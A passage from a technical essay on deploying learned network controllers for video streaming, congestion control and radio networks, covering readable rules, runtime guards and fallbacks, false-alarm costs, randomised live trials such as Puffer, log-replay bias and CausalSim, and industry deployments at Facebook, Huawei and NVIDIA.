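For video streaming, the evaluator could be Pensieve's simulator. The 142 test traces amount to about 7.6 hours of video, which the simulator can process in about 45 seconds. One copy could therefore score around 1,900 candidate rules a day. (The operator would need other traces for the final test.)

This kind of search could escape some of the local maxima that trap a neural policy. In the earlier example of a steady 2850 Kbps link, small increases in the probability of choosing 2850 Kbps lowered the reward at first. An LLM can replace "choose 1200" with "choose 2850" in a single edit, and the evaluator will give the new rule a higher score. But the search can only improve what the evaluator measures. If the traces contain no links with random packet loss, the scores won't favour a congestion controller that handles such links well.

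The title of *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025) suggests that some researchers have high hopes for generated code. An operator choosing among a generated rule, a distilled tree and the original neural network should compare all three with her current heuristic on the same held-out conditions.

### A readable rule in a closed loop

A short rule can look sensible and still perform badly once its actions affect its next inputs. Consider this one for choosing a bit rate:

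- If the buffer holds at least 15 seconds, choose 4300 Kbps.
- Otherwise, choose 1850 Kbps.

A reviewer might approve the rule because it selects high quality only when plenty of video is buffered. On a steady 2850 Kbps link, a four-second chunk at 4300 Kbps takes about 6 seconds to download and lowers the buffer by 2 seconds. A chunk at 1850 Kbps takes about 2.6 seconds and raises it by 1.4. The buffer therefore hovers around the rule's switching threshold, about 15 seconds. About 41 percent of chunks are at the higher rate, but never two in a row.

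The average bit rate is 2850 Kbps and playback never stalls. But each chunk at the higher rate causes two switches, and each switch costs 2.45 in Pensieve's QoE formula. The average reward per chunk is

2.85 − 2 × 0.41 × 2.45 ≈ 0.85.

A player that stayed at 2850 Kbps would earn a reward of 2.85, so this two-line rule loses 70 percent of the achievable reward. Code written by experts can also fail in a closed loop. For example, CC-Fuzz found a stalling bug in BBR.

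Readable rules do make such a fault easier to repair. Once a test reveals the switching, an engineer can see its cause in the two lines and add a third that chooses 2850 Kbps when the buffer holds between 10 and 20 seconds. With a neural network, she would have to retrain the policy and repeat every proof. An edited rule still needs new closed-loop tests, because changing one line also changes the states to which the other lines are applied.

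## Guarding a controller while it runs

An operator may never find every failure of her controller or prove every property she cares about. She can still limit the damage with a runtime guard, which monitors the controller as it runs and corrects or replaces its action when a predefined condition holds. The controller then only has to perform well when the guard does not intervene.

The designer of a guard must decide what triggers it, what it does, and when the controller resumes control. The trigger may be an input unlike the training data, a forecast of poor performance, or a match with a known failure. The guard can then correct the action, restrict it to a permitted range, or hand over to a heuristic. The controller may resume control at the next decision or only after a longer period.

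### Handing over in unfamiliar conditions

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built guards that replace Pensieve with a buffer-based heuristic when its decisions seem unreliable. They compared three triggers:

- **Novelty detection** looks only at the inputs. The guard regularly computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughputs. A one-class support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary around its training examples, then checks whether recent values fall inside. The heuristic takes over after three consecutive results outside.
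- **Policy disagreement** compares the action probabilities of five copies of Pensieve, which differ only in the starting weights of their neural networks.
- **Value disagreement** keeps a single policy but trains five neural networks to predict its future reward.

For the last two triggers, the guard drops the two outputs furthest from the average and adds up how far the other three lie from their own average. If the three remaining value networks predict rewards of 20, 21 and 22, the total is 2. If they predict 4, 22 and 40, it is 36.

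The guard hands over control when the variance of this total over the last five steps stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. This design can miss disagreement that is high but steady. If the total jumps from 2 to 36 and stays there, the variance rises at once but is back to zero by the fifth step. If the total is high and steady from the start of a session, the variance never rises. An operator who copies the design should probably also set a threshold on the total itself.

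Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network conditions: Norwegian 3G traces, Belgian 4G traces and four synthetic sets. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, which gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. To compare the triggers fairly, they set the thresholds so that all three guarded versions scored the same in matched conditions.

Pensieve beat the heuristic in all six matched tests, and the guarded versions scored between the two. The guards therefore reduced performance somewhat even when the training data matched the test conditions. In mismatched conditions, Pensieve usually did worse than the heuristic and sometimes worse than a player that picked bit rates at random.

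All three guards improved Pensieve's lowest, mean and median scores over the 30 mismatched pairs. Novelty detection had the highest mean and the highest minimum. Value disagreement had the highest maximum, probably because it can leave Pensieve in control on an unfamiliar link when the predictions agree. Policy disagreement did much worse, with a lower mean than random choice. The researchers suspect that the five copies had learned different good policies and so disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold then had to be lenient, so the guard missed real problems.

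Novelty detection was also the fastest to train. Its detector took less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight for each copy of Pensieve. All three methods needed at most about 4 milliseconds per decision.

These results come mostly from severe mismatches. Only two of the 30 pairs involve real traces on both sides, and the synthetic sets draw each throughput value independently of the last, unlike throughput on real links. The test is therefore weak evidence about the gradual drift that an operator is more likely to see. The paper also gives no rule for returning control to Pensieve.

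### Handing over before a promise is broken

A guard can also watch the controller's performance instead of its inputs. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) does this for a controller that allocates a mobile network's resources to slices and keeps learning while it runs. To learn, it has to try unfamiliar actions, some of which break the operator's promises to customers.

Each slice may accumulate a limited cost from poor service over a day of T = 96 decisions. The guard hands over when

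cost so far + μ + ησ ≥ T × C_max.

C_max is the permitted average cost per decision, 0.05 in the experiments, so the daily limit is 4.8. A neural network predicts μ, the additional cost if a rule-based policy runs for the rest of the day, and σ, the uncertainty of that prediction. The operator chooses η, which sets how cautious the guard is.

Suppose the cost so far is 3.0, μ is 1.2 and σ is 0.4. With η = 1 the sum is 4.6, and the learned controller stays in charge. With η = 2 it is 5.0, and the rule-based policy takes over until the end of the day. The guard is meant to switch at the last moment when the rule-based policy could still meet the guarantee.

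Liu and colleagues compared several versions on a test network. The figures are averages over the whole learning phase:

| Guard | Resources used | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 2.94% |
| Hands over once the limit is exceeded | 30.8% | 0.33% |
| Hands over on the forecast | 29.1% | 0.06% |
| Same, with large random errors in the forecast | 52.9% | 1.03% |

In a separate test, the rule-based policy used 52.2 percent of the resources and broke no promises. Poor forecasts therefore eliminated the learned controller's savings, and the controller still broke more promises than it did with a guard that made no forecast.

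Guards can also slow learning. Liu and colleagues exclude the rule-based policy's decisions from the training data, because those decisions don't reflect the learned policy, and acknowledge that handing control to the rule-based policy may delay progress. OnRL, a controller for video calls that learns in use, switches to a rule-based algorithm when its performance deviates from what is expected, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence of Things* (2024). *Loss-tolerant neural video codec aware congestion control for real time video communication* (2024) raises the same problem for OnRL.

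### Rules learned from a better heuristic

Handing over discards the controller's good decisions along with its bad ones. ReGuard makes smaller corrections, using the failures that its search has found. Hè and colleagues derive the rules in four steps:

1. ReGuard compares the controller's run in each failure scenario with the run of the best reference, usually a heuristic.
2. It marks a state as risky only if the scenario's regret exceeds a threshold and the reference does better from that state.
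3. It labels a risky state "back off" if the controller was too aggressive and "push harder" if it was too cautious. If the regret is small or the right direction is unclear, the label is "abstain".
4. A program called NetNomos looks for combinations of conditions that predict these labels. Each condition compares an input with its range on normal traffic, for example whether throughput is in the lowest tenth.

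One rule for Sage applies when packet loss is unusually high, delay is in the lowest quarter of its normal range and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. These conditions suggest that packets are being lost even though no queue has formed, so the guard increases Sage's action by a fixed step to make it send more aggressively.

Pensieve's rules instead set a minimum and maximum bit rate. If Pensieve's choice is outside this range, the guard picks the permitted bit rate that Pensieve gave the highest probability. Suppose Pensieve gives 60 percent to 2850 Kbps, 25 percent to 300 Kbps and 15 percent to 750 Kbps. If a rule caps the bit rate at 750 Kbps, the guard picks 300 Kbps. For Park, the rules limit the choice of servers in the same way.

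The guard intervenes only when a rule matches the current state and the controller's choice is not permitted. It keeps no memory of earlier decisions, so the controller regains control as soon as the state stops matching. The checks are fast enough for Sage, which makes a decision every 10 milliseconds. Each decision took 41 percent of that interval without the guard and about 50 percent with it.

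The first set of rules removed 85.0 percent of the performance gap for Pensieve, 80.0 percent for Sage and 79.1 percent for Park. ReGuard then searched for failures of the guarded controllers, added them to its data and learned all the rules again from scratch. The table lists the mean gap that each new search found:

| Controller | No guard | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
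| Pensieve (logarithm of the QoE gap) | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Sage (loss in score) | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Park (extra completion time) | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

These gaps are again only lower bounds. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, so an operator may not gain much from a third.

On normal traffic, the guard reduced the remaining gap by 19 to 36 percent. The absolute benefit was tiny, about a tenth of a percentage point for Park, but importantly, the guard did no harm.

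### Retraining on the failures instead

An alternative is to train the controller further on the scenarios where it fails. Hè and colleagues tried this with Sage on the lossy link where it had fallen far behind BBR. Fine-tuning recovered only part of the lost throughput and reduced Sage's throughput on normal benchmarks.

The other controllers had similar problems. Depending on the retraining method, the gap on normal traffic grew by up to 24 percent for Pensieve and 81 percent for Park. For Sage it grew about fifteenfold, which would turn a 1.7 percent loss into about 25 percent. The researchers attribute this to the neural network's shared weights, because an update that makes Sage more aggressive on lossy links also changes its behaviour elsewhere.

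The comparison is somewhat unfair to retraining. Fine-tuning used only difficult scenarios, so some loss on normal traffic is unsurprising. A sensible operator would include ordinary traces too. Sage also learned from recordings of its own runs in those scenarios, and the recordings may contain few examples of the right response. The experiment is good evidence against fine-tuning on failures alone, but a better mix of training data might work.

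### Action shielding on a radio network

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a different guard to open radio access networks, which are mobile networks whose standard interfaces let outside software control them. Its system, DeRAN, first converts a neural controller into short formulas or if-then rules. These are meant to imitate the neural controller, so they may still break the network's limits or the operator's service targets. DeRAN therefore adds an action shield, which checks every action before it reaches the network.

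The shield first corrects actions that break a fixed limit. For example, if the formulas allocate 60, 40 and 25 percent of the radio capacity to three slices, the total is 125 percent. The shield then divides each share by 1.25, which gives 48, 32 and 20 percent.

Some actions stay within every fixed limit but are still dangerous, because the harm depends on what happens next in the network. To catch these, a small neural network estimates the risk that an action will lead to a missed service target. If the risk is too high, the shield replaces the action with one that worked in the most similar recorded situation. An action is recorded for reuse only after the operator's network has met its targets for a set period.

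Lu and colleagues tested the shield on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones. For dividing capacity among slices, they measured the reward relative to the neural controller and how often phones missed their targets:

| Controller | Reward | Missed throughput targets | Missed delay targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller | 1.000 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN with the full shield | 0.782 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
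| DeRAN without correction of fixed limits | 0.763 | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| DeRAN without replay of earlier actions | 0.752 | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| DeRAN without a shield | 0.622 | 17.6% | 15.8% |

Both parts of the shield helped, and together they prevented violations and raised the reward. In a second task, which was moving phones between cells, replaying earlier actions cut the 99th percentile delay from 265 to 135 milliseconds, compared with 172 milliseconds for the neural controller.

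The experiments show how well a shield protects the formulas and rules, but they do not include a shielded neural controller. An operator who wants to keep her neural network would have to test it with a shield herself. DeRAN replays the action from the closest recorded situation, which may have little in common with the present when conditions are completely new, so she should also limit how different that situation may be.

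### The cost of false alarms

Failures are rare in a good controller, so even an accurate guard can be wrong most of the time it intervenes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 viewing sessions, the controller fails in 0.1 percent, or 1,000. A guard that catches 90 percent of these failures and intervenes needlessly in 1 percent of the other sessions would be right 900 times and wrong 9,990 times.

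| Sessions | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fails | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Controller works | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8 percent, are real. An engineer who investigated every alarm would usually find nothing wrong and might soon stop looking. If the guard acts automatically, the low share of real alarms matters less than how much harm each kind of error does.

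There are 11.1 false alarms for every rescued session, so the guard is worthwhile only if an average rescue gains more than 11.1 times what a false alarm loses. In He and Liu's tests, Pensieve scored 0.118 more per chunk than the heuristic robustMPC. If a false alarm loses that much, a rescue has to gain at least 1.3 per chunk, equivalent to about 0.3 seconds of stalling. Handing over would then make sense for failures that freeze the picture, but not for those that slightly reduce its quality.

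The 100 missed failures do as much harm as they would without a guard. A more sensitive trigger can catch more of them, but it may also cause many more false alarms. If the guard caught 99 percent of failures and misfired on 5 percent of normal sessions, it would rescue 90 more sessions and cause 39,960 more false alarms, or 444 for each additional rescue. That could still be right for a network that carries emergency calls, but probably not for video streaming.

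Keeping false alarms to 1 percent of sessions is harder than keeping them to 1 percent of checks, because each session has many checks. If a guard checks each of 48 chunks and raises a false alarm independently on 1 percent of the checks, 38 percent of normal sessions will have at least one. Requiring several alarms in a row before the guard acts lowers this number but delays the response. If chunks are four seconds long, three alarms in a row span 12 seconds of video, which may be long enough for the buffer to run empty.

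False alarms also do less harm when the intervention is small. An unnecessary cap on the bit rate affects one chunk, while an unnecessary handover in OnSlicing can last most of a day.

### Weak fallbacks, unstable switching and new failures

Unfamiliar inputs are a sign that the controller lacks relevant training, but the fallback heuristic may do no better. In one of the mismatched tests that Rotman and colleagues plotted for two of their training sets, Pensieve still beat the heuristic. Widely used heuristics can also perform poorly when a guard needs them. *Mowgli* (2024) describes a case in which Google Congestion Control (GCC), a heuristic for video calls, took three seconds to adjust its sending rate after bandwidth dropped. When the researchers used an approximate oracle to rearrange the actions in GCC's own logs, the bit rate rose by 19 percent and freezes fell by 80 percent. An operator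 should therefore test her fallback in the conditions that trigger the guard, starting from the network state that the learned controller would leave behind.

Switching can itself cause instability, because the guard becomes part of the closed loop. Suppose a faulty controller always requests 2850 Kbps on a link that carries 1850. Each chunk then stalls playback for about 2.2 seconds, and the reward per chunk is −6.4. A guard that forces 750 Kbps whenever the buffer is below 8 seconds prevents the stalls. But each chunk at 750 Kbps lifts the buffer back above 8 seconds, so the controller takes over and drains the buffer again. The bit rate changes at almost every chunk, and the reward is still only −0.15.

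If the guard instead keeps control until the buffer reaches 20 seconds, switches become much rarer and the reward rises to about 1.5, compared with 1.85 for a steady 1850 Kbps. Separate thresholds for taking and returning control are a simple remedy, but the guard must store whether it is currently in control. ReGuard's rules don't store this, so an operator who uses them should check for rapid switching in closed-loop tests.

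Closely combining a learned controller with a rule-based one does not necessarily stop its decisions from swinging between extremes. *Loki* (2021) found that learned controllers for real-time video occasionally failed catastrophically, and fused them with rule-based models. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the application performance of Loki via algorithm optimization*, observed that Loki's decisions often swung between the two ends of its permitted range, so it failed to follow changes in bandwidth. *Toward Optimal Live Video Streaming QoE* presents Loki-plus, which turns the rule into an equivalent neural network, then merges it with the learned one.

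A guard built from known failures may also miss new ones. When Hè and colleagues tested ReGuard's rules on failure scenarios generated by Indago, the rules removed only 22 percent of the gap for Pensieve and 36 percent for Park. They worked better on some other scenarios, removing 75 percent of Pensieve's gap on random links and 90 to 99 percent of Sage's on scenarios from *Genet* and from Gilad and colleagues' method. An operator should therefore test the guarded controller with a search method that wasn't used to create the rules.

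Novelty detection doesn't need examples of failure, so it could catch some of the cases that learned rules miss. But it won't detect failures in familiar conditions. The detector for Pensieve also used only throughput, so it could not flag a video with unusual chunk sizes as new. An operator could run both kinds of guard together, but would get more false alarms.

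## Trials on live traffic and what has reached production

Most of the results so far come from simulators, recordings and small test networks. A randomised trial is the most direct way for an operator to find out whether a learned controller improves service for its own users. The operator assigns each session at random to the new controller or the current one and compares the outcomes. Random assignment means that the two groups' connections differ only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the trial grows.

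### The Puffer trial

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, ran a live-traffic trial of video streaming. They built Puffer, a free website that streams American television channels live from a server in a university data centre. Puffer cuts video into two-second chunks and encodes each in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 Kbps. It randomly assigns each visit to an adaptive bitrate (ABR) controller, without telling the viewer which one. A viewer who changes channels starts a new stream but keeps the same controller.

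The main trial covered about eight months of 2019 and compared five controllers:

- **BBA** is a heuristic that limits the bit rate according to how much video is in the buffer.
- **MPC-HM** is a heuristic that plans several chunks ahead. It predicts throughput from the harmonic mean of the last five measurements.
- **RobustMPC-HM** is a more cautious version of MPC-HM.
- **Pensieve** is here a copy retrained for many different videos.
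- **Fugu** is the Puffer team's own design. It plans ahead like MPC-HM, but a neural network predicts how long each version of a chunk would take to arrive.

Fugu's neural network only makes predictions and does not choose the bit rate. Engineers can check each prediction a few seconds later, when the chunk has arrived. The network learned from recordings of Puffer's own streams, without a simulator.

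The analysis left out streams with less than four seconds of viewing, which were more than half of the total. Excluding data after assignment can bias a trial, for example if one controller drives viewers away immediately. Here the excluded share was 56 or 57 percent for every controller, so it probably made little difference. That left 637,189 streams with 13.1 years of video:

| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) | Average visit (minutes) |
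|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 | 33.6 |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 | 30.8 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 | 32.1 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 | 31.6 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 | 31.0 |

Only Fugu consistently beat BBA on both stalls and picture quality, measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the compressed picture with the original. Pensieve stalled about 11 percent less than BBA, but this difference may be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence intervals on stall time extended 13 to 21 percent either side of each controller's average. Pensieve's picture quality was 0.30 dB lower than BBA's.

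Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5 to 9 percent longer. The whole difference came from the longest 4 percent of visits, which lasted over three hours, and Yan and colleagues could not explain it.

### What became of Pensieve's advantage

The Pensieve paper reported a quality of experience 12 to 25 percent higher than the best existing scheme's. When the Puffer team ran the controllers on emulated links, using a method similar to the paper's, Pensieve again stalled the least, but on live traffic it had no clear advantage over a simple buffer rule.

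Pensieve may have fallen short on Puffer because it was trained on American broadband traces, in which throughput was distributed very differently. The researchers therefore trained another copy on traces from Puffer and tested it in January 2020 in a trial with 244,028 streams. This copy did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, so unrepresentative traces explain only part of the shortfall.

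The scoring also put Pensieve at a disadvantage. Pensieve maximises bit rate, while the trial measured picture quality, and the other four controllers knew the SSIM of every available version of the coming chunks. But BBA also delivered a higher average bit rate than Pensieve, so a different score might not have reversed the result.

The mix of connections also differed. Pensieve's original tests left out connections averaging 6 Mbps or more. On Puffer, connections below 6 Mbps accounted for only 14 percent of viewing time but 83 percent of stalls. An operator whose viewers mostly have fast connections has less to gain from any ABR controller.

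Training conditions mattered for Fugu too, since a copy trained on emulated links performed worse on live traffic than every other controller in the trial. Yan and colleagues think Pensieve could still suit a service that plays similar, pre-recorded videos over familiar networks. Their results come from a single server, and they don't know how well Fugu would work elsewhere.

### How many sessions a trial needs

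A trial has to be large enough to tell a real improvement from chance. A common approximation for the number of sessions needed with each controller is

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across sessions and δ is the smallest difference the operator wants to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

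Suppose the standard deviation equals the mean and the operator wants to detect a 2 percent change. She needs 16 / 0.02² = 40,000 sessions with each controller. To detect a 1 percent change, she needs four times as many, or 160,000 with each.

Stalls require far more data, because they are rare and vary greatly in length. Only 4 percent of Puffer's streams stalled at all. With about 127,000 streams per controller, confidence intervals of ±13 to ±21 percent imply a standard deviation of roughly 24 to 38 times the mean. (This is a rough calculation that treats streams as independent and equally long.) The table uses a value of 30 for stalls:

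| Outcome | Standard deviation / mean | Difference to detect | Sessions per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical measure | 1 | 2% | 40,000 |
| Typical measure | 1 | 0.4% | 1 million |
| Stall time | 30 | 20% | 360,000 |
| Stall time | 30 | 2% | 36 million |

The Puffer team warns that a year of video per controller, or about 49,000 streams, is not enough to establish a 20 percent difference in stalling. Many published improvements in adaptive bitrate streaming are smaller than that and come from live tests lasting hours or days.

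A trial large enough to compare averages may still miss rare failures. By the rule of three, 40,000 independent sessions without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 13,000.

Congestion controllers are harder to test because their connections share links. If an operator assigns half of her connections to Sage and half to BBR, Sage's sending rate affects how much capacity is left for BBR. The trial would show how the two controllers perform in competition, but not what would happen if she switched the whole network to Sage.

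She could instead run each controller on the whole network on alternate days, in random order, but each day would count as only one observation, however many connections it contains. If average throughput varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 percent, detecting a 2 percent change takes 16 × 0.10² / 0.02² = 400 days with each controller. Detecting a 10 percent change takes only 16 days with each. A data-centre operator can therefore establish a large gain within weeks, but may stop using the controller before there is enough data to establish a small one.

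### Why replayed logs mislead

Replaying old sessions with a new controller would take far fewer resources than a live trial. The usual method assumes that the new controller would have had the throughput recorded for each chunk, but that throughput depends partly on the chunk the old controller requested.

A simplified link can show the problem. Suppose it carries 4 Mbps, but every download loses half a second while the sender gets up to speed. The chunks are two seconds long:

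| Requested bit rate | Chunk size | Download time | Measured throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbps | 2 megabits | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 s | 2.0 Mbps |
| 4 Mbps | 8 megabits | 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 s | 3.2 Mbps |

A log from a cautious controller that requested the small chunk would record 2 Mbps. A simulator that replays that rate predicts that the large chunk would take 8 / 2 = 4 seconds, when it actually takes 2.5. With three seconds of video in the buffer, the simulator would predict a one-second stall that would not happen. With a log from a bolder controller, which would record 3.2 Mbps, the simulator would underestimate the small chunk's download time, predicting 0.6 seconds instead of one.

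*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) reports this bias in Puffer's data from more than 230,000 sessions on slow connections between July 2020 and June 2021. Puffer had assigned the controllers at random, so each should have had the same mix of connections. Yet the throughput recorded for BBA differed clearly from that for BOLA2, another buffer-based heuristic. When the researchers simulated BBA on BOLA2's recordings in the usual way, the predicted buffer levels looked more like BOLA2's than BBA's.

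Their simulator, CausalSim, separates the state of the network from the effect of the controller's choice. In symbols,

mₜ = F_trace(aₜ, uₜ) and oₜ₊₁ = F_system(oₜ, mₜ, aₜ).

Here aₜ is the chosen bit rate, mₜ is the measured throughput, and oₜ is the observed state of the player, such as its buffer level. uₜ represents the hidden network conditions, including the 4 Mbps capacity in the example. Ordinary replay assumes that mₜ would stay the same if aₜ changed. CausalSim makes the weaker assumption that uₜ would stay the same.

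The difficulty is that nobody records uₜ, and each moment in a log shows the outcome of only one action. Random assignment supplies the missing information. Since it gives every controller the same mix of networks, a correct estimate of uₜ should contain no clue about which controller was in use. CausalSim uses three neural networks to exploit this:

1. An extractor estimates uₜ from the action and the measured throughput.
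2. A discriminator tries to guess from this estimate which controller handled the session.
3. A predictor uses the estimate, the action and the player's current state to predict its next state.

Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the other two networks, which minimise

(oₜ₊₁ − ôₜ₊₁)² − κL.

The first term is the squared error of the predicted state ôₜ₊₁, and L is the discriminator's loss, weighted by κ. Subtracting L trains the extractor to remove every trace of the old controller from its estimate. To simulate a new controller, CausalSim keeps the estimated conditions from each moment of a log and predicts what would have followed from the new controller's actions.

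Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim by leaving one heuristic out of the training data and predicting its stall rate from sessions that used the others. CausalSim's error was between 2 and 28 percent, compared with 49 to 68 percent for ordinary replay and 29 to 187 percent for a neural network trained without the correction. When the old and new controllers made similar choices, all three methods worked well, and the uncorrected neural network was sometimes slightly better.

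The researchers then used CausalSim to improve BOLA1, a related heuristic that had stalled 82 percent more than BBA on Puffer. They suspected that its two adjustable parameters were poorly set. In two days they simulated more than 150 variants of BOLA1 and BBA, and chose a version of BOLA1 that CausalSim predicted would stall less than BBA. Ordinary replay predicted that the same version would stall 34 percent more than BBA.

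CausalSim had predicted that BBA would stall 58 percent more than the retuned BOLA1, and in a new live trial on Puffer it stalled 43 percent more. An exact match was unlikely because network conditions had changed between the two trials. The researchers could deploy only one variant, so this is a single successful prediction, but it was for a case where the two simulators gave completely different predictions.

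An operator needs some randomised data of her own to use CausalSim, but she can collect it with controllers she already trusts. CausalSim also isn't precise enough to establish small gains. It ranked BOLA1 and BOLA2 in the wrong order because their true results were close. The assumption that uₜ stays the same is less safe for congestion control, where a sender's rate affects how other senders behave.

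### Facebook's one-week trial

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned ABR controller called ABRL on Facebook's website. The team, which included two of Pensieve's designers, had trained it in a simulator on more than 100,000 recordings of Facebook sessions.

The policy that reached viewers was a simple formula. The researchers had noticed that the neural network's decisions were roughly linear in the predicted bandwidth x and the buffer level o, so they fitted

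target bit rate = ax + bo + c.

The player then chose the highest available bit rate below the target. With hypothetical values of a = 0.8, b = 50 and c = −100, a predicted bandwidth of 2000 Kbps and a 10-second buffer would give a target of 2000 Kbps, so the player would pick 1850 Kbps from Pensieve's list of bit rates.

In a one-week trial with more than 30 million sessions worldwide, the formula raised the average bit rate by 1.6 percent and reduced stalls by 0.4 percent compared with Facebook's existing heuristic. Viewing time rose by 0.2 percent. On connections slower than 500 Kbps, the bit rate rose by 5.9 percent and stalls fell by 2.4 percent.

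The increase in bit rate is convincing, because the 99 percent confidence interval was above zero on every day of the week. The reduction in stalls is not convincing, and Yan and colleagues interpret it as no larger than statistical noise. If stalls vary as much on Facebook as on Puffer, detecting a 0.4 percent change would take about 900 million sessions with each controller.

Mao, Chen and colleagues call the gains "rather modest" and suggest this is because ABRL used only the information that the existing heuristic already had. They consider Bayesian optimisation, which tunes the parameters directly, more practical than reinforcement learning for such a simple policy. They expect reinforcement learning to become more useful with richer inputs, such as the viewer's region or the content of the video.

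### A campus network in Nanjing

A wireless network has few radio channels, so nearby access points often have to share one. In *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs* (2022), Iacoboaiea, Krolikowski and colleagues describe a learned controller from Huawei that assigns the channels. They tested it on a campus in Nanjing with 30 access points and several thousand connected devices on a typical day.

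The controller trained on a simulated copy of the network, partly because random experiments would have disrupted the real one. Training required more than a million decisions, which took eight hours in simulation but would have taken about 19 years on the live network at one decision every ten minutes.

In the live test, the team alternated weekly between the learned controller and an older method. The learned controller reduced the load on the busiest access points and moved some of it to quieter ones. But it changed the channels every ten minutes, while the older method set them once a day from past traffic. The improvement may therefore come from adjusting more often, and a heuristic that ran every ten minutes might have done as well.

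The team did not assign sessions at random, so the weeks also had different traffic. They tried to correct for this by comparing moments when the network's average load was the same. Iacoboaiea and colleagues report that their controller has run on operational networks for months, longer than Facebook's trial. However, they describe these months as tests, so those months of testing are not evidence that customers adopted the controller permanently.

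### NVIDIA's controller in a network card

In data centres, the obstacle can be speed. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, wanted to run a learned congestion controller on the network card itself. A message and its acknowledgement take only about 10 microseconds in a data centre, so they set a limit of about 2 microseconds per decision. The card also has room for only a few hundred bytes of controller data and cannot calculate with decimal fractions in the usual way.

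The original neural network had an internal memory of past conditions and took 450 microseconds per decision, even after the team had shrunk it. A smaller network without internal memory took 17 microseconds. The team then trained at most ten decision trees, with four levels of questions each, to imitate the smaller network, which cut the time to 0.9 microseconds. Converting to trees made the controller about 19 times faster, and the rest of the 500-fold improvement came from removing the memory.

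The effect on a small cluster with seven network cards was dramatic. The table shows the results when 64 connections sent data to one receiver:

| Version | Time per decision (microseconds) | Link capacity used for new data | Packets lost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with memory | 450 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Neural network without memory | 17 | 31% | 60,000 |
| Decision trees | 0.9 | 86% | 1.6 |

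In simulation, where the team gave the trees and the smaller neural network the same decision time, they performed almost identically. The neural networks therefore failed on the real cards because they were slow, not because they had learned a worse policy. With only 16 connections, and so less congestion to react to, the neural networks used 91 percent of the link and the trees used 86 percent.

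On a larger cluster of 64 machines, the team compared the trees with two heuristics, DCQCN and Swift. When many machines sent to one, DCQCN used slightly more of the link than the trees but had much longer delays. When every machine sent to every other, the trees carried more data than DCQCN with less delay. The trees never lost more packets than either heuristic. The tests ran on production network cards, but the traffic was artificial, most tests lasted 30 or 60 seconds, and the team had to write its own version of Swift.

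### Is opacity what blocks deployment?

The published cases only partly support the claim that operators reject learned controllers mainly because they can't understand them. If the claim were true, some controllers with clear benefits on live traffic should be going unused for that reason.

Facebook's trial is the best evidence that opacity matters. The team chose the linear formula, despite its worse performance, so that engineers could understand and check the policy. In simulation, video stalled 0.8 percent more with the formula than with the neural network on average, and 8.9 percent more at the 95th percentile. The average increase was twice the 0.4 percent reduction in stalls that the team measured in the live trial.

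Huawei's researchers also write that network engineers need to trust the algorithm before it runs unattended on thousands of customer networks, and that technical benefits alone are not enough. In addition to explanations, they recommend long tests on real networks and keeping the older system as a fallback until engineers trust the new one. DeepMind's controller for cooling Google's data centres similarly began by only making recommendations to human operators. An operator can take all these precautions without understanding the neural network.

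In video streaming, the lack of a large benefit seems at least as important as the difficulty of understanding a learned policy. Pensieve did not clearly beat BBA on Puffer, so an operator had little reason to replace BBA even if she could read every rule in Pensieve's policy. Retuning BOLA1's two parameters cut its stall rate by a factor of 2.6. An operator who has never properly tuned her heuristic may gain more from tuning it than from switching to reinforcement learning, and she would have less new software to maintain.

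The value of a small gain also depends on the size of the service. Facebook's viewers watched millions of hours of video a day, so a fraction of a percent less stalling would save them years of waiting every day. A small streaming company would have to employ engineers to train and maintain the controller, but the same percentage reduction would save its viewers only a few hours.

NVIDIA's immediate problem was the amount of computation its neural network needed. Fuhrer and colleagues say that limits on memory and decision time partly explain why no learned congestion controller was in production in 2022. Explaining the neural network would not have made it fast enough. Decision trees solved the speed problem and also happen to be easier to read, so NVIDIA's use of them is not evidence that readability was what mattered.

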